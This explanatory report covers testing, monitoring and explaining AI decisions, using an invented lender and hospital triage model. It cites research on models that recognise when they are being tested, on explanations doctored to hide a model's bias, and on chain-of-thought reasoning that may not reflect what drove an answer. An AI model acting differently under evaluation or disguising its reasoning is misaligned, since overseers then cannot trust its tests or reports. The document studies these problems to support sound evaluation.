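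The vendor replaces the model twice a year, and each new model has to pass the test again. Testing with fresh messages would take 2,000 hours a year, even without the searching. The hospital could save most of that time by keeping the messages its clinicians have already labelled and running each new model on them. But the old messages will gradually stop resembling current mail, and they stop being a useful test if the vendor learns which ones its model got wrong and trains the next model on them. The hospital would do better to keep the set secret and replace part of it each time.

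### Failure rates too low to test

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerated failure rate makes the test ten times longer, which makes testing impractical for some systems. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) applied the same reasoning to software such as aircraft controls. Their example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. With a single copy running, the expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years.

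Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be in a program after watching it run without failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it even odds of running for another 1,000. They would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours before giving it even odds of lasting another billion. Any confidence beyond that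 has to come from what they believed before the test.

A vendor's good record provides only limited evidence that its next product will meet its target. If all n earlier products met their targets, and the observer again starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the next product an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of doing so. After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%, and they consider even that optimistic because the products may differ in ways that matter.

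Safety engineers outside AI accept this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult.

These results do not rule out the hospital's test, because 1 in 10,000 is a far less strict target than an aircraft's. Butler and Finelli also found that testing becomes feasible for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing to meet the aircraft target. They warned, however, that someone must decide whether each answer is correct. In Case B, this checking accounts for nearly all of the cost.

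The results also do not show that inspecting the model's internals would solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, including mathematical proofs about a program's design, and concluded that even a combination of them raises confidence only modestly. Whether inspecting a neural network finds faults that tests miss is a separate question. For the most dangerous uses, the safer conclusion is that designers should limit what the component can do.

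### When the bound stops holding

All of these figures assume that the test messages resemble those the model will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to the next. A vendor's figures from another hospital are therefore weak evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) describe a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was in use in more than half of US hospitals. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients.

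Even a representative sample can contain too few people from a particular group. If 1 in 100 urgent messages comes from someone writing in a second language, the hospital's 29,956 messages include only about 300 from this group. Even if the model missed none of them, the test would show only that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the group's messages, a limit 100 times higher than the one for patients as a whole.

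Results also go out of date through drift, a change in a system's performance after release because the data, the use or the model has changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three ways in which the data can change:

- The inputs change, but the right answer for any given input does not, as when a hospital starts serving a different population.
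- The mix of answers changes, as when flu season brings more sick patients.
- The right answer for the same input changes, as when a new guideline makes a symptom urgent.

New equipment can have a similar effect. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that switches to a stronger MRI scanner and finds that its algorithm performs worse on the new images.

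A vendor's update can invalidate the test. According to Littlewood and Strigini, there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and the only way to trust a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without a failure. The hospital can use its contract to require notice of updates and access to the old version while it tests the new one. It can also run the same few hundred messages through the vendor's model every night and compare the labels with the previous night's. An unexpected change would suggest that the vendor has altered the model, but it wouldn't show whether the new version is better or worse.

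The calculation fails in a different way when people search for inputs that produce the output they want. In Case A, a dishonest broker could keep adjusting the figures on an application until the model approved it, then use the same trick for other clients. The model might be wrong about only 1 in 10,000 ordinary applications, but that wouldn't protect against someone who knew how to write an application it gets wrong. Testers can search for such tricks themselves, but they can't infer from the number they find how many remain.

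A language model's success on one task is also a poor guide to its success on another that looks similar. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave business consultants realistic work to do with or without GPT-4, then a leading model. Consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results on tasks that suited the model, but on a task the researchers had chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Newer models might well manage that task, but users would still have to find their limits. A hospital that has tested its model on judging urgency should not assume that it can also pick out complaints or requests for prescriptions.

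Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, a longer test will give a more precise result without correcting the error.

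In Case B, testers can largely avoid this problem by running the model on real messages as they arrive and recording its labels without acting on them, so that nothing distinguishes the test from ordinary work. The problem is much harder to avoid in tests for hidden objectives or dangerous abilities, because testers usually have to invent the situation.

### How often anyone monitors

Many of these failures appear only after release, so someone has to watch for them. Few makers of medical AI have publicly committed to doing so. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices on the US market, which found a prospective study for surveillance after release for only 62 of them, or 9%. The reviewers relied on public FDA summaries, so the true share may be higher.

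More recently, Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 to registered clinical trials, and only 3 to trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Trials are different from monitoring, and the researchers note that the FDA also has monitoring that it doesn't publish. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026).

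Problems can emerge after a device is authorised. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in either the FDA's adverse event database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. The most frequently reported problem among the recalled devices was that people had not used the device as its maker expected, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

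Dolin and colleagues propose monitoring with a series of statistical tests that have known error rates. The first test compares recent inputs with those from before release. It doesn't require correct answers, so it can run often. If the inputs have changed, staff collect correct answers for a sample and test whether performance has dropped by more than an agreed amount, or below a fixed minimum. If it has, they look for the groups of patients most affected.

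The proposal covers predictive models such as risk scores, but not language models. It would suit Case A fairly well, except that the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its performance test could also work in Case B, because the model's output is a simple label that a clinician can mark right or wrong.

When correct answers are scarce, the performance test can miss a large decline, because the model is assumed to be still good until the data show otherwise. Under the zero-failure bound, by contrast, the model is assumed to be bad until it has passed. If the hospital's clinicians rechecked 500 urgent messages a month and the miss rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, they would find no misses in about six months out of ten. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, they would find about five in the first month.

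## Choosing a model people can read

Testing and monitoring can make a closed model safer to use, but for some decisions an organisation can choose an inherently interpretable model instead. It still has to test that model, but its staff can check any output against the steps that produced it.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A points-based scorecard assigns a whole number of points to each answer on a form, adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. Such scorecards are much older than machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces them back at least to a 1928 model of parole violations, and doctors have written hundreds by hand.

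Software can now choose the points from data. *Psychological AI* describes a method that selects a few inputs, fits a regression and rounds the coefficients, on the principle that giving up some precision can improve prediction. Rudin thinks rounding tends to produce inaccurate scorecards, so she prefers to search directly for the whole numbers that fit best, with a penalty for every extra row. This is much harder to compute, but specialised software can do it in minutes for a moderate number of inputs.

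A rule list is a short series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits decides the output. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
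- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list treats two prior offences differently at age 22 than at age 40, which a plain scorecard cannot do because it adds the points for age and for offences separately. The software that produced the list minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the software keeps a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

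An additive model replaces the points with curves. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives its general form:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each x is an input such as income, and each f is a curve showing how much that input adds or subtracts at every level. A widely used version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from small trees like those in Case A, except that each tree uses only one input. The income trees therefore add up to a single curve, which the lender can print on one page. The software can also add a few terms that depend on two inputs. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), these terms make additive models substantially more accurate while keeping them readable.

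### One applicant, from inputs to decision

Suppose the lender in Case A replaces its boosted trees with the five-row scorecard below, and someone applies for a loan. Both the lender and the scorecard are invented.

| Question | Points available | Applicant's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under 2,000 euros: 0; 2,000 to 3,499: 12; 3,500 or more: 22 | 2,800 euros | 12 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 40%: 0; 20% to 40%: 14; under 20%: 26 | 900 euros, or 32% | 14 |
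| Time in current job | Under 1 year: 0; 1 to 4 years: 8; 5 years or more: 15 | 3 years | 8 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | Two or more: 0; one: 15; none: 30 | One | 15 |
| Age of oldest credit account | Under 2 years: 0; 2 to 7 years: 7; over 7 years: 12 | 9 years | 12 |
| Total | | | 61 |

The applicant's score of 61 is below the cut-off of 70, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender has set the scale so that at 70 points, 16 people repay for every one who defaults, and every 20 additional points double those odds. At 61 points the odds are 16 × 2^(−9/20), or about 11.7 to 1. The lender expects about 1 in 13 applicants with this score to default, compared with 1 in 17 at the cut-off.

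The reasons for the refusal are in the table. The applicant lost 15 points for the missed payment, 12 for existing debts and 10 for income. Anyone can also work out what would have changed the result. Cutting debt payments below 560 euros a month would bring the total to 73, and an income of 3,500 euros would bring it to 71. Two more years in the same job would bring it only to 68.

Cofone argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that people can game a scoring system only if they can easily change what it measures without really improving their standing. An applicant who sees this table and pays down debt to earn 12 points has usually become a better risk. The argument is weaker for inputs that the lender does not verify, such as a job history that applicants type in themselves.

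### Whether an explanation can match a closed model

Rudin bases her case for using models like these in high-stakes decisions on claims about how faithful explanations are, how accurate simple models are and how many good models a dataset allows.

She reasons that a completely faithful explanation of a closed model would be the model itself, and the organisation could discard the original. An explanation simple enough to read must therefore differ from a complex model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know whether it is wrong about their case.

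An explanation can predict every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model calculates it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a tool that used only age and criminal history could have produced the same pattern.

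This argument works against any readable substitute for a whole complex model, but not against narrower statements. For example, the EU's highest court suggested the kind of statement that says a higher income would have changed the result. If a rerun of Case A's boosted trees confirms that, the statement is exactly true of the model. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, and that such a statement doesn't help staff weigh facts missing from the database. Those are good reasons to want more than a single "what if" statement, but they don't make the statement unfaithful to the model.

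### The recidivism comparison

Rudin claims that simple models often perform as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. The best-known evidence comes from COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS, which uses up to 137 inputs, with a linear model that used seven. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time and the linear model 66.6%. A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

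Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and again found that a simple statistical model was at least as accurate as COMPAS (68% against 65%). They also showed that some of these percentages mean little. In a second dataset, COMPAS and the simple model were both right 89% of the time, but predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime is just as accurate, because only 11% of defendants were.

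Lin and colleagues also checked how well each method ranked people by risk. On two other datasets, adding ten inputs, such as employment and substance use, improved the simple model's ranking. So a very short model can lose useful information even when its accuracy looks unchanged.

The comparison shows that COMPAS, with 137 inputs and a secret formula, performed no measurably better than a model with two inputs. It is weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because COMPAS isn't an example of it. Experts designed the tool from surveys, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. Having so many inputs may even do harm. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five.

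Credit scoring is a closer parallel to Case A. In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest asking entrants to build a closed model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports no difference in performance between readable and closed models on that data, though this evidence covers only one dataset and comes from a contestant.

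### What recent benchmarks show

Larger comparisons show a gap. The benchmark introduced in *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given dataset. The table gives scores from the November 2026 results in *TabAbax* (2026). Its last column shows how much lower the error of each dataset's best method was than the listed method's, averaged across datasets, so a smaller number is better.

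| Model | Readable? | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Error the best method would remove, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes, if short | 988 | 1,070 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, if short | 1,254 | 1,302 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 1,416 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | No | 1,859 | 1,845 | 7.6% |
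| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 1,920 | 4.4% |

On classification tasks such as predicting default, the 98-point gap means CatBoost would beat the additive model on about 64% of datasets. The additive model's error is modestly higher, by roughly 4%. If the lender's boosted trees misranked 20% of pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, an additive model with the average gap would misrank about 21%. The gap is much wider for predicting amounts, such as how much the lender would lose in a default, where CatBoost leads by 371 points.

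Tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many tables, have changed the comparison. They use past cases supplied by the user to make a prediction for a new one, without further training. TabPFN-3.5 would beat the additive model on about 96% of the classification datasets and CatBoost on about 93%. A lender that keeps boosted trees may therefore already be giving up more accuracy than it would lose by switching to an additive model.

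It is uncertain how far this applies to Case A, because the lender receives 500,000 applications a year and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that even the larger TabArena datasets have at most 100,000 training examples. Researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, in which a foundation model produces the curves of an additive model in a single step.

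Other studies are more favorable to readable models. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence against such a trade-off, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026). Billa and colleagues also compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. No method consistently performed best on classification, so a lender that gets poor results from one readable model can't conclude that the others would fail too. Methods designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train.

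A static benchmark tests every method on the same fixed data, so it also leaves out the improvements people make after reading a model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came after her team interpreted the results, found errors in the data and processed it again. But such gains have to be large to close a gap like the one between additive models and the newest foundation models.

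### Many good models

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that a good simple model exists. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it almost equally well. She calls this group the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The larger and more varied the group, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read.

Rudin presents this as a probable explanation, with no guarantee for any particular dataset, and whether it holds depends on what counts as almost equal. She measures closeness to the best boosted trees, and by that standard many datasets probably have an additive model in the group. Far fewer will if the standard is the best foundation model. For some data, such as images, no simple model comes close to the best complex one.

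A lender can compare the accuracy of readable and closed models by training both on its own records. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and adding complexity in stages, measuring the gain each time. Rudin suggests that the law could require any organisation that introduces a closed model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were.

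The lender can then estimate what the difference costs. If it approves 300,000 loans a year and the readable model raises the default rate from 4.0% to 4.1%, 300 more loans will default. The lender can weigh the losses on those loans against the cost of producing and defending explanations for a model it cannot read.

### Where the option ends

All of these models need inputs that each mean something on their own, as income does. A single pixel in an X-ray does not, so a scorecard of pixels would not help a radiologist.

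Rudin describes a partial solution for images, a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to examples from a known species and add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from, though they are harder to train. A person can see which examples the network matched, but its learned measure of similarity is still hard to interpret.

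Free text falls in between. The hospital group in Case B could build a scorecard that adds points for phrases such as "chest pain", and staff could read every row. But the scorecard would add the same points for "no chest pain since Tuesday" and "my father had chest pain". The group could instead have a language model fill in a short form, with questions such as whether the patient has pain now, and apply a readable rule to the answers. Nurses could then check the form against the message, but they couldn't see how the model arrived at its answers.

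A general-purpose language model has no fixed list of inputs and no single output to score. It may summarise a letter and then write a program. Making such a model readable by design requires building the network itself differently.

### Language models built to be readable

The most thorough attempt so far is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit connected to only a few others.

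They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to choose whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without the model losing the ability to do it. The remaining parts and connections formed a circuit, the subset of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

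The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that record to the end of the text. In general, the models could still do a task when the researchers disabled everything outside its circuit, but did it badly when they disabled only the circuit.

Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. One model tracked nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause the model to produce the wrong ending. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

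Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect the method will never produce a frontier model. The researchers also had to do much of the reading themselves, spending about a day on each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple. Even so, the bracket circuit had so many connections to the rest of the network that it would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

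A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This makes sparse models more useful for research but does not reduce their cost.

Concept-based language models, which developers have been building in 2025 and 2026, make a smaller change. Most of the network stays as it is, but near the end its signals must pass through a layer of named concepts, such as "medication" or "polite tone". The model computes each next word from a weighted sum of those concepts. A reader can see which concepts made a word more likely and turn a concept down to see how the output changes.

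Because the constraint affects only part of the network, developers have applied it to models with billions of weights. They need training text labelled with the concepts, usually by another model. The calculation that determines how strongly "medication" is present remains opaque. A list of concepts also can't cover everything in language, so designers often add an unnamed channel to preserve the model's ability, but people can't read what passes through it.

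For Case B, a sparse model is not an option for now. A concept-based model could show a nurse that "breathlessness" had made it more likely to label a message "urgent", but the hospital would still have to test how often the model missed breathlessness.

### Readable models that mislead

A model of a readable type can still be too long to read. An additive model with Case A's 40 inputs has 40 curves, and it could also include terms for any of the 780 pairs of inputs. A decision tree can contain 200 conditions. Rudin acknowledges this problem but says length is often avoidable, since older methods may use 200 conditions where five would work as well. She also notes that a large model's individual decisions can have short explanations, as when an applicant needs to see only the rule that applied. An auditor, however, still has to read the whole model.

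A short model can mislead too, because people tend to read it as a description of the world. If income and time in a job usually rise together, the software can move points from one to the other with little effect on accuracy, and an applicant may wrongly conclude that changing jobs makes people default. Two scorecards from the same Rashomon set might refuse different applicants, each with a clear and truthful reason. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* warns that preparing the data may change an input's unit or meaning, so that a curve labelled "income" no longer shows euros.

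People can read a row without knowing what it stands in for. A scorecard might give points for a postcode that closely tracks birthplace, and nobody would notice without comparing outcomes across groups. The model may also predict the wrong thing, even if every row looks sensible. Cofone points out that a system built to predict the cost of healthcare does not predict the need for it.

But these faults are easier to find and repair in a readable model. An analyst who sees the score fall as income rises can question the data or require the curve never to fall. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of constraint well suited to financial risk scoring. The same fault could go unnoticed in several hundred interacting trees. This advantage depends on someone with the right knowledge reading the model, and on the lender testing it by group as carefully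 as it would test a closed one.

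## Giving reasons for a single decision

A lender that keeps its boosted trees still has to tell applicants why it refused them, and it can't get the reasons directly from the model as it could with a scorecard. It needs a separate method to work out which inputs mattered for one applicant, such as Shapley values, which divide the result among the inputs, or counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision.

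### Dividing a refusal among three inputs

Suppose Case A's model has only three inputs: monthly income, monthly debt payments and history (the number of missed payments in the past two years). It outputs an approval probability, and the lender approves at 0.50 or above. One applicant has an income of 2,400 euros, debt payments of 900 euros and two missed payments. The model gives this person 0.20, while the average for all applicants is 0.70. The lender wants to know how much of the 0.50 difference between the two each input accounts for.

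The method starts by working out what the model would predict from only some of the applicant's details. The model needs a number for every input, so the method keeps the applicant's own values for those details and fills in the rest from other people's applications. It runs the model on many of these mixtures and averages the predictions.

| Inputs known | Average approval probability |
|---|---|
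| None | 0.70 |
| Income | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.50 |
| History | 0.65 |
| Income and debt | 0.35 |
| Income and history | 0.55 |
| Debt and history | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.20 |

The effect of an input depends on which other inputs the model has already received. Debt lowers the probability by 0.20 if it is added first, but by 0.35 if it is added last. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a group's winnings among its members when each member's value depends on who else is present. Applied to a model's inputs, his method adds them in every possible order and averages the change each one causes.

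| Order of revealing | Change from income | Change from debt | Change from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Income, history, debt | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Debt, income, history | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Debt, history, income | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| History, income, debt | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| History, debt, income | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
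| Average (Shapley value) | −0.142 | −0.267 | −0.092 |

Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to −0.50, the whole difference between this applicant and the average. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, d is the number of inputs, and S is any set of the other inputs, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in the average output v when i is added to the known inputs S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For income, the shares are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 each when S contains only debt or only history, and 1/3 when S contains both.

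The formula guarantees that the contributions add up to the full difference, that two inputs with identical effects get equal contributions, and that an input which never changes the output gets zero. These guarantees make the division consistent, but other descriptions of what the model did could also be reasonable, because the table of averages depends on how the lender filled in the unknown inputs.

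### From three inputs to forty

Each input can be known or unknown, so three inputs have eight possible combinations. Case A's real model has 40 inputs, which have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that ran the model a million times a second would need almost 13 days to try every combination once for a single applicant.

Contributions take less computation for boosted trees because the model's score is the sum of the scores from its trees. An input's contribution to the total is therefore the sum of its contributions to each tree, and a small tree uses only a few inputs. If the model has 500 trees and none uses more than four inputs, there are at most 16 combinations of inputs to evaluate per tree and 8,000 in total. TreeSHAP, a widely used program, reduces the computation further by following the branches of each tree. The resulting contributions normally explain the raw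 score, before the lender converts it into a probability.

Other models need an approximation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe KernelSHAP, which tries a sample of the combinations and fits a simple additive formula to the results. Because the sample is random, two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different contributions. If two inputs are nearly tied, their order in the refusal letter might depend on the run, so the lender should repeat the calculation with a larger sample until the order stops changing. Payment systems that must respond within milliseconds can use another model trained to predict the contributions directly, though this adds some error.

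### What would have changed the decision

In 2018, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using counterfactual explanations to explain automated decisions without describing the model's internal workings. A counterfactual explanation describes a situation, as close as possible to the real one, in which the decision would have been different. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

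To find one, a program searches for changed inputs that bring the model's output to the required level while staying near the applicant's real values. It needs a common scale for "near", since 300 euros of income and one missed payment are not comparable. A usual solution is to divide each change by the amount that the input typically varies between people. Suppose this is 800 euros for income and 250 euros for debt payments, and the lender reruns the model for the same applicant:

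| Change to the application | New approval probability | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments fall from 900 to 560 euros | 0.51 | 340/250 = 1.36 |
| Income rises from 2,400 to 3,900 euros | 0.50 | 1,500/800 = 1.88 |
| Debt payments fall to 700 euros and income rises to 2,700 euros | 0.50 | 200/250 + 300/800 = 1.18 |
| Missed payments fall from two to none | 0.41 | Still refused |

The smallest successful change combines less debt with more income. But an applicant on a fixed salary would find the first row more useful, which is why Wachter and her co-authors favoured offering several counterfactuals.

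The last row shows how the two methods differ. Missed payments contributed to the refusal, so they have a Shapley value, but a clean record alone would not have reversed the decision. The lender also could not have calculated the other rows from the Shapley values, because a contribution of −0.267 for debt doesn't determine how many euros of debt the applicant would have to repay.

### Writing the notice

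The lender can combine the two results, using the Shapley values to rank the reasons and the counterfactuals to show what would have helped:

> We have refused your application. The main reasons, starting with the most important, were:
>
> 1. your monthly debt payments of 900 euros;
> 2. your monthly income of 2,400 euros;
> 3. two missed payments in the past two years.
>
> A computer model assessed your application. With your other details unchanged, it would have approved the loan if your monthly debt payments had been 560 euros or less, or if they had been 700 euros and your monthly income had been 2,700 euros. We may change the model, so we cannot promise this result for a future application.

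The numbered reasons address the US duty to give specific principal reasons, and the paragraph below them gives the kind of account that the EU's highest court suggested. The notice omits the decimals because an applicant couldn't use them. With 40 inputs, the lender would also have to shorten the list. According to CFPB guidance, a separate US law on credit reports generally limits the key factors disclosed with a credit score to four.

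A lender can correctly identify the factor behind a refusal and still describe it misleadingly. The CFPB gives the example of an applicant refused because of their profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, because the model scored the profession. The lender must state the real factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

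### How the calculation can mislead

The Shapley values above compare the applicant with all other applicants. If the lender compared them only with approved applicants, whose average might be 0.80, the gap to divide would be 0.60 instead of 0.50. Missed payments are probably rarer among approved applicants, so history would count for more and might outrank income. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Two lenders with the same model could therefore both follow the rules and give the same person different reasons.

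Some software compares each applicant with a single fixed baseline, such as a case with zero for every input. An applicant with no missed payments then matches the baseline on payment history, so the software assigns that history a contribution of zero, no matter how much the clean record helped. To see whether the choice of baseline matters, the lender can recalculate a few hundred refusals with another reasonable baseline and count how often the top reasons change. It should then choose one baseline, record why, and use it for every applicant.

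When inputs are correlated, a lender that fills in unknown inputs from other people's applications can create impossible applicants, such as someone who earns 1,200 euros a month and pays 2,000 euros on a mortgage. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may mean little. The lender can avoid this by filling in only values that are plausible given the known inputs, but an unused input can then receive a contribution because it is correlated with one that the model uses. For example, a refusal notice might cite a postcode that did not affect the score. For a legal notice, the first method is usually better, because the reasons given must be factors that the model scored.

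Correlation between inputs can also lower a reason's rank. If the lender recorded credit card payments and loan payments as separate inputs, debt's −0.267 might split into two contributions of about −0.133. Income, at −0.142, would then rank first, even though debt as a whole contributed more. The lender can prevent this by adding up the contributions of related inputs before ranking them.

Explanation methods disagree, as these choices would suggest. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values on the same models and data, and no version was best on every measure. Versions that singled out a few inputs also tended to react more to small changes in a case. The version that used zero as its baseline ranked the inputs differently from those that drew on real data. When methods disagree about the reasons for a refusal, the lender can change the disputed inputs and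 rerun the model. This will show if a supposed main reason hardly affects the output, though it won't settle which ranking is right in general.

A dishonest lender could exploit the disagreement by choosing whichever method gives the most respectable reasons, or it could tamper with the model. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a hypothetical developer who finds that an income-prediction model is biased and, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model so that its explanations no longer reveal it. The researchers showed that such retraining could drastically change the results of leading explanation methods for neural networks with little loss of accuracy. A regulator who saw only the altered model would have no original explanation to compare. It would do better to compare decisions across groups, because any remaining unequal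 treatment will show in the model's outputs.

A counterfactual can be true but useless to the applicant. A search might find that the model would have approved the applicant if they were ten years older or had opened their first bank account in 2009. The lender can restrict the search to things people can change, but if age was decisive, the notice would omit the real reason. It is better to report that reason and give the practical advice separately.

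Even practical advice can fail, because applicants can rarely change one thing without changing another. An applicant who uses savings to pay off a loan has lower debt payments but also less in savings, so if the model counts both, the probability may not rise as promised. The lender can test for this by tracking applicants who follow its advice and reapply. If many of them reach the stated figure and are still refused, the advice is wrong, even though each counterfactual accurately described the model.

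### Whether a language model's written reasons count

For Case B, the hospital might hope to rely on the model's own explanation, which would be simpler. That explanation may not be the real reason for the decision, as in the earlier example of the model that described carrying the 1. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought, and any language model will give a reason if asked. A nurse could read, for example, that the model marked a message urgent because the patient was short of breath.

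Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

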